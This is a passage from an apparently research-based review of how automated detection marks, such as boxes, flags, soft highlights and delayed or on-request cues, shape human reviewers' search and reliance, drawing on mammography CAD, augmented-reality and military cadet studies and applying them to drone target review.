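The reviewer would also have to search the unmarked ground in many pictures where there was nothing to find. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, by Kunar, Watson and colleagues, cites an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. When half the displays contained a tool, observers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed up to 30%.

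Several things seem to make people miss more targets when targets are rare. People become less willing to report a target, although their ability to tell targets from non-targets (*d′*) doesn't change. They also give up sooner, and eye-movement records show that most misses in rare-target searches happened because people stopped before they had looked at the target. Some misses are slips of the finger, which a button for correcting answers can reduce. Hurrying also contributes, but the higher miss rate remained when researchers told people to slow down or made them wait before answering. Telling reviewers to take their time may therefore help less than expected.

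In 2017, Kunar and colleagues tested how software marks affect searches for rare targets. Volunteers searched real mammograms (breast X-rays) to which the researchers had added images of masses. In one experiment with computer-aided detection (CAD), volunteers looked for a single type of cancer that they knew in advance. They missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but missed a large proportion when it was wrong.

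Two further CAD experiments used a range of cancerous and benign masses, which is closer to what a radiologist faces. Correct marks again reduced misses, and incorrect ones increased both misses and false alarms. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the software's mark. Some of the harm may therefore come from automation bias rather than attention narrowing. Some people may have seen the mass but judged it differently because the software had not marked it.

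The researchers no longer saw a low-prevalence effect when participants searched for a range of masses with the help of computer-aided detection (CAD), but misses still rose when the CAD marks were wrong. The marks may have influenced where participants looked more than their expectation of finding anything did.

A good detector also makes unmarked targets much rarer than targets in general. Kunar and colleagues put the share of British screening mammograms with a cancer at about 0.86%. If software marked 75% of those cancers, about one case in 465 would have an unmarked one. A reader who searched carefully outside the marks would nearly always find nothing. Users of a military detector that marked 95% of vehicles would have even less reason to keep searching there.

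Evidence from clinics is thinner and mixed. Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancers into the normal work of a screening service over six months, and readers missed more of them than when cancers were common. Other clinical studies found that rarity had little or no effect. Kunar and colleagues cite work by Zheng and others suggesting that CAD marks might reduce the detection of cancers in unmarked areas, but that work involved few radiologists and used cases with far more cancers than a screening service sees.

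### An experiment with no clear loss

*Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) found much less harm. In the study, 52 non-experts searched 100 artificial images for small clusters of calcium deposits, which can be a sign of breast cancer, with and without software prompts. The prompts appeared only after people had searched the image unaided, as in a screening clinic that uses CAD as a second look.

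Prompts made people much better at finding the clusters that the software marked. For clusters it left unmarked, detection did not differ statistically significantly with and without CAD. The comparison is sound because both conditions used the same targets.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest loss. Dividing the reported *t* statistic by the square root of the number of people gives the average difference in standard deviations, which measure how much the difference varied between people. For marked targets, the gain was about 1.6 standard deviations. For unmarked targets, the difference was about 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 0.4 on one side of zero and about 0.2 on the other. This interval is compatible with a small loss, but not with one as consistent across people as the gain for marked targets.

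Even so, before any prompts appeared, the 48 people for whom the eye-tracker worked searched significantly less of each image in the CAD condition than in the condition without it. No marks were on the screen yet to attract their eyes, so they apparently searched less because they knew the software would give them a second chance, which is the "safety-net effect" in the paper's title.

Du-Crow's and Drew's teams therefore both found that people look at less of the picture when software helps them, but they disagree about whether this makes people miss more. The timing of the marks may explain the difference. In Drew and colleagues' displays, people gave the marked areas much of the time they might have spent elsewhere. Du-Crow and colleagues' participants had already searched the whole picture once, even if hastily, before any marks could influence them. They then searched again with the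 marks and may have found some clusters they had missed the first time.

The targets also differed. A person may notice a cluster of bright specks slightly away from where they are looking, but telling a T from an L usually requires looking directly at it. If so, a lower coverage figure would matter less for the specks, because the eye-tracker records only where someone looks, and the researchers have to decide how far around that point the person can see. Both explanations are guesses, but an experiment that used one set of pictures and changed only the timing of the marks could test the first.

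The result complicates a popular compromise, in which a reviewer studies the unannotated picture first and then sees the overlay. This may well protect against the influence of the marks. But a reviewer who knows that boxes are coming may give the plain picture only a quick look, in which case the organisation gets less than two full searches. A reviewer who never gets the overlay does not have this reason to search less carefully, although knowing that a colleague will check the same frame might have a similar effect.

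Marks also don't always make people work faster. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of people reading CT colonography, a scan used to look for polyps, or growths, in the bowel. Computer-aided detection (CAD) drew readers' attention to polyps sooner, but readers also spent longer interpreting the scans. A supervisor can't rule out narrowed attention by checking that reviewers take plenty of time, because they may spend all the extra time on the marked areas.

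### Marks laid over the view

Augmented-reality displays draw marks on a transparent screen so that they appear to lie on the scene behind it. These marks differ physically from a box on a drone picture, but the viewer faces the same choice between following the mark and searching the rest of the view. Wickens, Gore and Hooey (2009) describe early aviation research in which pilots using head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent panel in front of the windscreen, were more likely to miss an unexpected aircraft or vehicle entering the runway. A later meta-analysis confirmed this effect.

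Those researchers also tested N-SEEV, a computer model that predicts whether a person will notice an event, based on how conspicuous the event is, how much effort it takes to look there, how much the person expects it and how much it matters. The correlation between its predictions and the miss rates in published studies was 0.73, so the model accounted for roughly half the variation. Most of these factors make a vehicle hidden from a detector hard to notice. It has no box to make it conspicuous, it may be some distance from the boxes the reviewer is checking, and the reviewer doesn't expect it. Only its importance would make the reviewer more likely to notice it, and the reviewer can't know about that until they have seen it.

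Warden and colleagues' 2023 experiment added incorrect cues to the room search. Its 56 participants looked for a target among 48 objects, either unaided or with an arrow, a map or a picture of the target. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other. The arrow and the map, which gave a location, helped more than the picture. But when the most effective cue was wrong, participants also more often followed it without examining the object it led them to.

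The researchers relate this to an older study by Yeh and others, in which soldiers received cues about possible enemies that were right 85% of the time. The cues appeared either on a hand-held screen or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped more than the screen when it was correct, but caused more trouble when it pointed to a non-target. Headset cueing also made soldiers less likely to detect other high-priority threats that had no cue. A reviewer looking at a boxed truck and an unboxed launcher is in a similar situation, except that the soldiers could turn their heads and a reviewer can see only what the camera recorded.

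The marks themselves may cause part of this loss by getting in the way, apart from any effect on attention. In their 2022 paper, Warden and colleagues attribute some of the earlier losses on small, uncued targets to this clutter. Switching off the overlay removes the clutter immediately, but it may not undo the narrowing of attention, because a reviewer who has already seen the boxes can remember where they were and keep concentrating on those places.

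The most recent result is also the least certain. Warden's 2024 dissertation reports three experiments, on a wide desktop display, in an augmented-reality headset and in a moving virtual-reality scene. In each, people searched for a routine target, which might have a cue, and for a less expected but more important target, which never did. Cues made the search more efficient, and people tended to follow wrong ones, but there was only a trend towards more misses of the unmarked, important target. This was a fairly direct test of attention narrowing, and the evidence was weaker than expected from the drone experiment of 2000.

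One reason may be that Warden's participants knew the important target was part of their task, even though they expected it less often than the routine one. Reviewers would not have that awareness of a launcher in a place where nobody has thought to look for one. If awareness explains the weaker result, telling reviewers what the detector tends to miss could help them find some of the targets that the marks cause them to overlook. The form of the marks may matter too, since a firm rectangle and a faint highlight might not attract the eye equally.

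### From laboratory displays to a hidden launcher

A launcher hidden from a detector shares the main feature of the unmarked targets in these experiments, which is that a person could see it but no mark on the screen points to it. It is also rare, and the detector works well enough on other things for reviewers to depend on it. Those conditions should narrow a military reviewer's attention somewhat, as they did for students and volunteers, but none of the experiments shows how much.

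An opponent who hides a launcher can also place a wooden decoy a few hundred metres away, which would give the detector something to box and the reviewer something to examine. The closest parallel in the experiments is Kunar and colleagues' misplaced marks, which increased misses. A decoy might cause more misses than a misplaced mark, because a reviewer who is satisfied at having caught one deception may be less inclined to look for another.

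Reviewers have some advantages over the laboratory volunteers. A garish patch on a truck may catch a person's eye, whereas the unmarked targets in the experiments had no such conspicuous feature. The truck may also have tracks leading to it or stand where no civilian would park. A volunteer looking for a T among Ls has no equivalent to a trained analyst's knowledge of where to look.

Experience could make analysts either more or less likely to miss targets outside the marks. Experienced analysts may have a fixed routine for searching an image, which marks would disrupt less than a beginner's search. But they have also had longer to learn that the detector is usually right. In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, Wickens (2005) lists complacency caused by automation among the causes of attentional tunneling, along with head-up displays and compelling three-dimensional displays. He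 also discusses the statistical difficulty of generalising from the laboratory to real accidents. People in experiments meet rare events far more often than they would at work because researchers need enough cases to analyse.

Most of these tests also used small or still displays. A drone reviewer watches moving video and may miss what a boxed vehicle does next while looking away to search a treeline. The reviewer therefore has a good reason to keep watching the box, and narrowed attention could do more harm with live video than with a still picture that a person can go back over. A second person could search a recording of the video without this conflict, if there is time before the strike.

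Removing the marks stops them from drawing the reviewer's eyes, but it doesn't make the search thorough. Wolfe's observers searched images without marks and still missed up to 30% of the rare tools. A reviewer looking at an unannotated frame after four thousand empty ones would be in much the same position, and would also lack the boxes that pointed to the ordinary trucks.

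## Boxes, flags and faint highlights: how the form of the mark changes review

Boxes help a reviewer find ordinary trucks, but the reviewer may then search less of the ground between them. Several displays fall between boxes and no marks at all. Software can flag a whole picture without pointing to any place in it, tint suspicious areas instead of outlining them, or hold its marks back until the reviewer asks for them or has given an answer. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly on medical scans and simple laboratory pictures. The finding that most complicates the case against boxes is that radiologists given wrong results by a machine made fewer mistakes when the machine also drew boxes.

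### Wrong results with and without a box

In an experiment at Rhode Island Hospital between 2020 and 2022, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer, and the radiologists had to decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In the first session they worked alone. In the other three they believed they had help from AI programs, but the researchers had made up all the results. The made-up results were correct for 78 X-rays, but were "normal" for four that showed cancer and "abnormal" for eight that didn't.

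The AI result appeared as a word in the corner of the picture, and the experimenter read it aloud. In one session the radiologists were told that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. In the last session the results would stay on file, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the result was "abnormal". One radiologist saw through part of the cover story, so the analysis covers the other five. The table gives their errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

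| Session | Cancers missed when the AI gave "normal" | Needless scans ordered when the AI gave "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results did harm however they were presented. Working alone, the radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers, but when given a wrong result of "normal" they missed between a fifth and a third. They missed fewer in the session with boxes than in the matching session without them, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04).

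Five radiologists and four cancers give 20 answers per session, so the difference between 33.0% (about seven misses) and 20.7% (about four) is two or three answers. The session with boxes also always came last, because the boxes would have revealed where the cancers were for any later session. By then the radiologists had seen every X-ray three times, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Practice can't explain the harm from wrong results, though, since the unaided session came first and had by far the fewest misses.

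On the 78 X-rays where the AI's result was correct, the radiologists did better in all three AI sessions than alone, and they found more of the cancers when a box accompanied the result. The experiment therefore gives no reason to hide the box while still showing the result. A viewing program might do this by hiding the boxes on a drone picture while a side panel still shows "2 targets detected". The reviewer would still know the detector's answer but would lose the easiest way to check it.

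### What a box gives the reader to check

When software flags a chest X-ray as abnormal without drawing a box, the radiologist has to search both lungs for something that may not be there. Chest X-rays are full of faint shadows, so a reader who expects a problem will usually find a candidate. A box narrows the search to one place, and if the radiologist sees only two ribs crossing there, they have a good reason to reject the result. Similarly, a reviewer of military imagery can dismiss a "launcher" box drawn around a bus much more easily than a message that there is a launcher somewhere in the frame.

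This explanation fits the eight false alarms, but they are weak evidence for it. The drop in needless scans with boxes, from 86.0% to 80.5%, was not significant, and the rate fell just as far without boxes when the radiologists believed the result would be deleted.

The clearer improvement was on the missed cancers, whose pictures had no boxes. The program drew boxes only for "abnormal" results, so a cancer with the result "normal" looked the same in both sessions. The researchers suggest that boxes saved the radiologists effort on the marked pictures and left them more for the rest. That is plausible, but they did not measure effort, and the order of the sessions is a simpler explanation. Even if they are right, reviewers of drone imagery would benefit only if they could spend the saved effort on unmarked frames, and not if supervisors assigned them more frames because they worked faster.

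A box can therefore help a reviewer reject a false object or correct a label, but it helps little against a good decoy. If a patch hides a launcher from the detector, the reviewer has no box to check.

Boxes can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2024 study by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated AI. The AI justified its diagnosis with either a box around the important area or similar pictures from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example pictures. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples. Physicians also spent less time considering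 the advice when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was right.

On these figures, a box gains 7.5 points over example pictures when the advice is right and loses 2.5 when it is wrong, so boxes give better results overall unless the advice is wrong in more than 75% of cases. Neither form protected people well from bad advice. Every case came with advice, so the study can't show how many errors the physicians would have made without it. The bad advice was a wrong diagnosis with a justification attached, which resembles a mislabelled vehicle more than a hidden one.

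The two studies are compatible because they compared boxes with different things. The Rhode Island radiologists did better with a box than with a verdict alone. The physicians in the 2024 study always had some justification, and they accepted the box faster than the other kind.

### A flag for the whole picture

A flag on the whole image seems like a safe compromise because it can't draw the eye away from anything inside the image. Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, tested this on luggage screening with two aids that both made mistakes. One drew a green circle around a possible target, and the other drew a green border around any image it classified as containing one.

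People relied on the circle more appropriately than on the border. They also did better when the circle was more reliable, whereas a more reliable border helped little more than a less reliable one. It is probably harder to learn how far to trust a border, because someone who searches a flagged bag and finds nothing can't tell whether the flag was wrong or the search was careless.

A border also leaves nearly all of the search to the person, because it doesn't show where in the picture to look. Giving the location roughly halved search times in the toy-brick experiment. A border saves time mainly if people skip the pictures it doesn't flag, which are where a hidden target would be.

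Goh then took the aids away. People who had used one did better than people who had never had one, and the advantage was greatest for those who had used the more reliable circle. Eye-tracking showed that people spent longer inspecting the target with the circle than with the border, so they may have learned more about what targets looked like. Accurate boxes might similarly train reviewers to read unannotated images, though not to find targets that the detector never marks.

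A written message is another kind of flag. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 students look for cancers in mammograms with a message beside the picture instead of a mark on it. Each student saw 300 pictures, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy pictures, so fewer than one flag in five was right. Some groups saw a message only when the software flagged a picture, while others also saw one, such as "Cancer Absent", for every unflagged picture.

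Moving the machine's answer off the picture did not stop the students from relying on it too much. They raised more false alarms when a message indicated cancer and, overall, missed more cancers when no message did.

The groups that saw a message on every picture missed more cancers than those that saw only flags, and had a wider gap between flagged and unflagged cancers. An explicit all-clear seems to have discouraged searching more than the absence of a message did. These were separate groups of students, and no group worked without messages, so the experiment can't show whether showing only flags was better than having no software. But it gives a good reason not to print "no targets detected" on an unmarked frame, particularly when an opponent may have caused the lack of marks.

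More cautious wording did not clearly help. When Patterson and Kunar compared "Cancer Likely" with "Cancer Present", students distinguished cancers from healthy tissue slightly better with the definite wording. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious pictures and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers. A general warning may work better than a hedged message, since *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* supports telling readers beforehand that the software makes mistakes. However, Patterson and Kunar note that in earlier work, marks on the picture still seemed to attract people's attention even when they had been told to ignore them.

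### Faint highlights

A detector's confidence varies continuously, but a box is either drawn or not. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) proposes showing that confidence as a graded highlight, stronger where confidence is higher. It argues that people could rely on an imperfect detector more sensibly if they could see its confidence, and that faint highlights would be easier than boxes to combine with their own search.

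Their first experiments used grids of 100 handwritten digits, in which people had to click on every 2. Simulated software gave each digit a confidence score between 0 and 1, tending to give high scores to the 2s and low scores to the rest. The probability that a 2 scored below some value *x* was

*P*(score < *x*) = *x*^*θ*,

where a higher *θ* meant better software. In the graded display, a higher score made a digit darker. In the all-or-nothing display, every digit that scored above 0.5 was dark and the others were pale.

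The weakest software in the comparison had *θ* = 1.5, so about 35% of the 2s scored below the 0.5 threshold. The all-or-nothing display would darken six or seven of the ten 2s, along with about 32 of the other 90 digits. A 2 with a score of 0.45 would look the same as a digit with a score of 0.05. In the graded display, the 2 would be noticeably darker, so a target that narrowly missed the threshold would still attract some attention.

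The 41 people who completed this comparison found targets faster with graded highlights. The differences between the two displays were small to medium (0.22 to 0.53 standard deviations). In an earlier experiment with 25 people, the same weak software cut the time to find eight targets from 11.4 seconds without highlights to 10.7 with them. Kneusel and Mozer say they tried several ways of analysing those data, so the saving should be treated with caution.

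In those experiments, people knew how many targets to find, which removed the temptation to stop early. Another experiment put up to two targets in each grid and let 31 people decide when they had finished. Graded highlights from better software led to fewer misses and faster searches, and people spent about as long on empty grids as they did without highlights. Random highlights appeared to make people miss more. This experiment had no all-or-nothing display, so it can't show whether graded highlights prevent misses that boxes would cause.

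Kneusel and Mozer also had people look for McDonald's restaurants in satellite photographs. A trained detector marked the pictures with either red boxes, six per picture on average, or a red tint that was stronger where the detector's confidence was higher. They report that the tint outperformed the boxes here too. In the first experiment, 84 people searched pictures that each contained exactly one restaurant and kept clicking until they found it. This tests how quickly people find something they know is there, but not whether they would give up on a target the detector had missed.

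How the software fades its highlights matters for hidden targets. In the digit grids, low confidence made a digit pale and hard to see against the background. A military display that worked this way would fade a launcher from view if an opponent had fooled the detector. The satellite version avoids this by adding colour without changing any pixel's brightness, so an area with no tint looks as it does in the unannotated picture.

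A tint could reveal some patched objects that a box would not. Suppose a detector normally gives a truck a score of 0.9 and draws boxes above 0.5. A patch that halves the score to 0.45 removes the box but leaves the tint at half its usual strength. The table that Woo and Lee reproduce includes printed patches with about this effect. A patch that pushed the score close to zero would remove the tint as well. The reviewer would also see faint tints on sheds, boulders and anything else that looked slightly like a truck, and would need to check many of them to benefit.

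Kneusel and Mozer knew of only one other comparison of this kind, in which groups of 12 to 15 people judged which of six patches of coloured dots was the target. Rings around the patches showed the software's output. People answered more accurately, and no more slowly, when the rings varied in colour with the software's confidence than when they were simply present or absent. The advantage was weaker in the next experiment, which also included blocks where only 10% of displays had a target. People still missed a larger share of the targets in those blocks, whichever rings they saw. A third experiment put an asterisk beside each patch instead of a ring. Varying the colour of only those asterisks that passed the usual threshold was still better than showing them all in the same colour. Varying the colour of existing boxes might therefore bring much of the benefit, but not for a hidden target,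 which would still have no box.

### Boxes and glows in a virtual street

*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022) tested a soft highlight in a moving scene. Forty soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guarded a checkpoint while a figure in uniform walked towards them among civilians. They had to use the figure's camouflage to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy, and report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. In one block of trials a yellow box surrounded the figure, in another a soft yellow glow did, and in a third the figure had no mark. The software also marked about a third of the civilians by mistake.

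Neither the glow nor the box clearly changed how often soldiers misidentified the figure. The soldiers decided when the figure was 27.7 m away with no marks, 27.3 m away with the glow and 25 m away with the box. At the speed the figure moved, the box probably delayed them by less than a second. They reported the civilian in the window 87.5% of the time, with no overall difference between the displays.

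The glow did no better than the box at keeping attention on the rest of the scene, and in one comparison it may have done worse. With the glow, soldiers reported 90% of the civilians who appeared at random times but only 81% of those who appeared while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. They also rated the glow more frustrating than no marks, at an average of 45 versus 36. The glow's grainy texture may have flickered as the figure moved, and several soldiers complained of eye discomfort.

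This tests Kneusel and Mozer's idea only indirectly, because the glow was just a softer outline that did not vary with the software's confidence. The approaching figure always had a mark when marks were in use, so the test covers false marks but not missing ones. The civilian appeared in most trials, which gave soldiers a good reason to keep checking the windows that they would not have with a rare hidden target. The test does show that a highlight that works on a still picture may be unpleasant on video, which drone reviewers usually watch.

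Gardony and colleagues suggest keeping an ordinary box and showing the uncertainty beside it. They cite the coloured-dot experiments as evidence that graded marks reduce attention narrowing, but those experiments measured accuracy and speed, not where people looked.

### Marks only on request

When marks appear only on request, reviewers see the unannotated picture by default. People in the Air Force radar test had a switch for the boxes, but the results don't include how often they used it. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) measured how often people asked for the marks.

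Twenty students searched 1,000 mammograms with marks that appeared immediately and 1,000 with marks that appeared only on request. Each set had 100 pictures with a cancer. Of these, 60 had a mark in the right place, 20 had a mark in the wrong place, and 20 had no mark. A quarter of the healthy pictures had a false mark. When marks were on request, students first answered without them, then chose whether to see the software's result and answer again.

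Participants who could request the marks did so on only 34% of pictures. They asked slightly more often when there was a cancer (39.9% against 34.5%), but the difference was not significant, so they were not reliably asking when they needed help. They missed 32% of cancers with marks on request and 26% with marks shown at once, but their false alarm rate was lower with marks on request (17% against 30%). At those rates, a reviewer of 1,000 military images, 100 of them containing targets, would miss six more targets with marks on request than with marks shown at once, but report about 117 fewer false ones.

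Nearly all the extra misses seem to have come from cancers the software had marked correctly, because students often did not ask to see the mark. The two conditions did not differ significantly for cancers with a misplaced mark or no mark. Showing marks only on request therefore lost some of the software's help, with no demonstrated benefit where the software failed. The students were also working carelessly, and Kunar had to discard about 14% of responses because they came within a fifth of a second, too fast for anyone to have searched the picture.

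Other studies are more favourable to software that gives its assessment only on request. Kunar describes work by Hupse and colleagues (2013), in which readers of mammograms did better with software they could consult than with automatic prompts, although cancers were common in that test and some images appeared more than once. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues (2020), people searching for a letter could click on a location to get the software's assessment of it, which reduced the harm from incorrect advice. That experiment compared on-request software with no software, and people earned points for good performance, which may have encouraged them to consult the software more often.

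When a reviewer clicks on one place instead of revealing every mark, the software scores only that place, so it can't draw attention away from anything else. Clicking could also expose a patch, because a reviewer who gets a score of 2% for an obvious truck has found an error worth reporting. But the same score for a blurred or half-hidden truck might lead the reviewer to drop a correct suspicion. The reviewer also has to notice an object before clicking on it, so this display can't help with a truck that both the person and the detector have overlooked.

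The time added by asking for a second look depends on how often people ask. In Kunar's second experiment, a second look at a picture took about half a second. If second looks took as long when students chose them, asking on a third of pictures would add less than a fifth of a second per picture on average. A busy reviewer might still never ask, to save that time.

### An unaided look before the marks

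A display can show the plain picture first and always add the marks after an initial answer, instead of leaving the choice to the reader. Kunar notes that US rules for mammography software require this order. Earlier research on radiologists supports it, at least as a way to limit harm. Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 study by Zheng and others in which marks shown with the picture made readers miss more of the unmarked targets, while marks shown after a first interpretation had little effect of any kind.

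Kunar found a larger advantage. Another 20 students completed the same task with marks shown at once and with marks shown after a first answer. They missed 29% of cancers when the marks came at once and 21% when the marks came second, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement did not apply equally to every kind of picture:

| Mark on a picture with a cancer | Misses when marks came after a first answer |
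|---|---|
| In the right place | More than with marks at once (11% against 6%) |
| In the wrong place | Fewer than with marks at once |
| None | No significant difference |

The last row corresponds to a target hidden by a patch, and looking first did not clearly help in that case. An experiment with 20 people could easily fail to detect a modest benefit, but the result gives no reason to expect a large one.

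The scores may also somewhat overstate how much misplaced marks improved detection. Students reported only whether the picture contained a cancer, not where it was. A student who saw nothing at first could notice a mark on healthy tissue, change the answer to "present" and be right by accident. The response times fit this explanation, since the first look took 1.25 seconds on average and the second 0.52, which left little time for another search. Kunar concludes that students probably trusted the software to have spotted something they had missed, but acknowledges that some may have been responding to the wrong area.

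In breast screening, an accidentally correct "present" may still be useful, because the patient returns for further tests that could find the cancer. In targeting it is much more dangerous, because a reviewer can be right that a frame contains a launcher but, misled by a box around a civilian lorry, mistake the lorry for it. Any military test of this method should make reviewers point to the object.

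Students were also slower to accept correct marks when they had already committed to an answer. Kunar suggests that they looked for reasons to keep it. As a result, they missed nearly twice as many correctly marked cancers, which is the method's drawback on ordinary imagery where the detector works. Du-Crow and colleagues also found that people search the plain picture less when they know marks are coming, but Kunar argues from her results that this drawback doesn't outweigh the benefits.

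The second look took about 40% as long as the first. At the students' pace, it would add roughly an hour and a half for 10,000 frames. A system could reduce this by comparing the reviewer's first answer with the detector's output and bringing back only the frames where they disagree. The reviewer would then never see marks on most frames and would have a specific disagreement to resolve on each of the others. No experiment described here tested that arrangement.

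The system would need to keep both answers, because the first is the only one that the detector's marks on that frame could not have influenced. Kunar scored the final answer, as most organisations probably would. If someone else follows up whenever the first answer and the detector disagree, that person could still catch the error when the marks lead a reviewer to change a correct answer.

In the Rhode Island experiment, radiologists agreed with wrong "abnormal" results more often when they believed the AI's result would stay on file (86.0%) than when they believed it would be deleted (80.5%). The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to leave a record of disagreeing with the machine. A military reviewer may be similarly reluctant to overrule a detector, especially if an investigator could later see that the detector was right. Recording the reviewer's first answer before the marks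 appear reduces this reluctance, because the reviewer doesn't yet know whether that answer differs from the detector's.

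## Soldiers given machine labels and advice

In the Rhode Island experiment, radiologists missed far more cancers when a machine wrongly labelled the X-ray normal. Soldiers might resist wrong advice better, since they train to decide for themselves whether a target is hostile, but they might also resist good advice. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

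Hiding the detector's marks could protect reviewers from manipulation if they defer to the detector, but it would change little if they mostly ignore the marks, in which case the detector would also be of little use. Much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes that people defer to the machine. Three recent experiments with military personnel found less deference than that writing predicts, though none tested the conditions in which deference is most likely.

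### Shooting decisions with mock labels

In August and September 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each cadet played a gunner controlling a remote weapon from 500 m away to protect a reconnaissance team. The cadets watched filmed clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached, and could shoot by aiming a crosshair with a mouse and clicking. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

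In one series of clips, a person in civilian or military clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other series, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers made three versions of each clip, with a correct text label, an incorrect one or none. They wrote the labels themselves to imitate the output of software such as Athena AI, a commercial targeting aid. Each cadet saw 12 of the 24 clips. The correct response was to shoot if the person carried a weapon and to hold fire if they carried a camera or phone.

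Labels had no significant effect on the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. The researchers analysed each series of clips separately in each round, and none of the four statistical models showed a label effect.

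| Footage | Correct with a correct label | Correct with an incorrect label | Correct with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Blurred (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

The paper reports these percentages for the first series alone, but the average of each row matches the overall rate for both series, so they probably cover all the clips. If so, each percentage in the second row comes from about 108 decisions, and the difference between 72.2% and 66.7% is six decisions.

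The cadets' most common mistake was to shoot someone holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report correct rates on the clear footage of 96.1% for holding fire and 68.9% for shooting, and conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. However, if half the clips showed a weapon, as the design implies, those rates would average 82.5%, not the overall 77.6% that the team reports. The rates do produce 77.6% if they measure how often cadets were right when they held fire and when they shot, and if cadets shot in about 68% of clips, which would mean that they shot too readily.

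A correct label should have helped most with the camera, which had an unusual shape. But the models estimate one average label effect for both objects in a series, so clips of the easily recognised rifle would have diluted any benefit from labelling the camera.

### What 27 cadets can rule out

A difference that is not statistically significant could plausibly be due to chance, but it may still be real. In the first series, 27 people each watched six clips of the blurred footage, which produced only 162 decisions. For a person in military clothing with a rifle, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87.3% with an incorrect label and 69.6% with no label. An effect of nearly 18 percentage points would matter a great deal to a gunner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

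The model works with *log-odds*. If *p* is the probability of a correct decision, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The estimate for having no label was −0.55, with a standard error of 0.31, so its 95% confidence interval is

−0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or −1.16 to 0.06.

This estimate compares clips without a label with the average of all three versions. Converted back from logarithms, the interval shows that the odds of a correct decision without a label could be 31% to 106% of that average. That range includes no effect, but also odds more than two-thirds lower. The usual conversion to probabilities gives about 72% for clips without a label, rather than the published 69.6%, but the uncertainty is just as large.

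If the difference is real, cadets did better with a wrong label than with none, perhaps because any label made them look harder at the object. Luck is at least as good an explanation. The four models contain eight label estimates, and even if labels had no effect, there was nearly an even chance that at least one estimate would come this close to significance.

On clear footage, cadets were right 2.7 percentage points more often with correct labels than with incorrect ones. If their decisions were independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +11 points. Large harm from wrong labels is therefore unlikely when people can see the object well. The interval is wider for blurred footage, where a reviewer would need more help. Nearly half of the second group of cadets were in their second year, compared with none of the first group, so blur may not explain all of the fall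 in accuracy.

The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong about as often as they were right. When there are only two plausible answers, such advice is no better than a coin toss. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. If four of a cadet's 12 clips had wrong labels, in random order, the cadet had about a 75% chance of seeing one within the first three clips.

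A more accurate detector would probably have influenced the cadets more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Australian team recommends that labels in future tests be correct 80% of the time. For now, the team's result mainly shows that cadets don't follow labels they have reason to distrust.

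After each labelled clip, cadets reported how the label had affected them. On the blurred footage, 45.2% of answers about incorrect labels described a negative effect, and 37.7% of answers about correct labels described a positive one. Both shares were higher than on the clear footage. Some cadets may have felt drawn towards a label without changing their decision. Cadets were also highly confident when they were wrong, and confidence was higher on the blurred footage than on the clear footage. As in the Air Force radar test, a commander could not have used the viewers' confidence to find their errors.

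### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

The West Point experiment that Kahn and colleagues describe used advice instead of labels on a picture. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and some of its features were partly or fully hidden.

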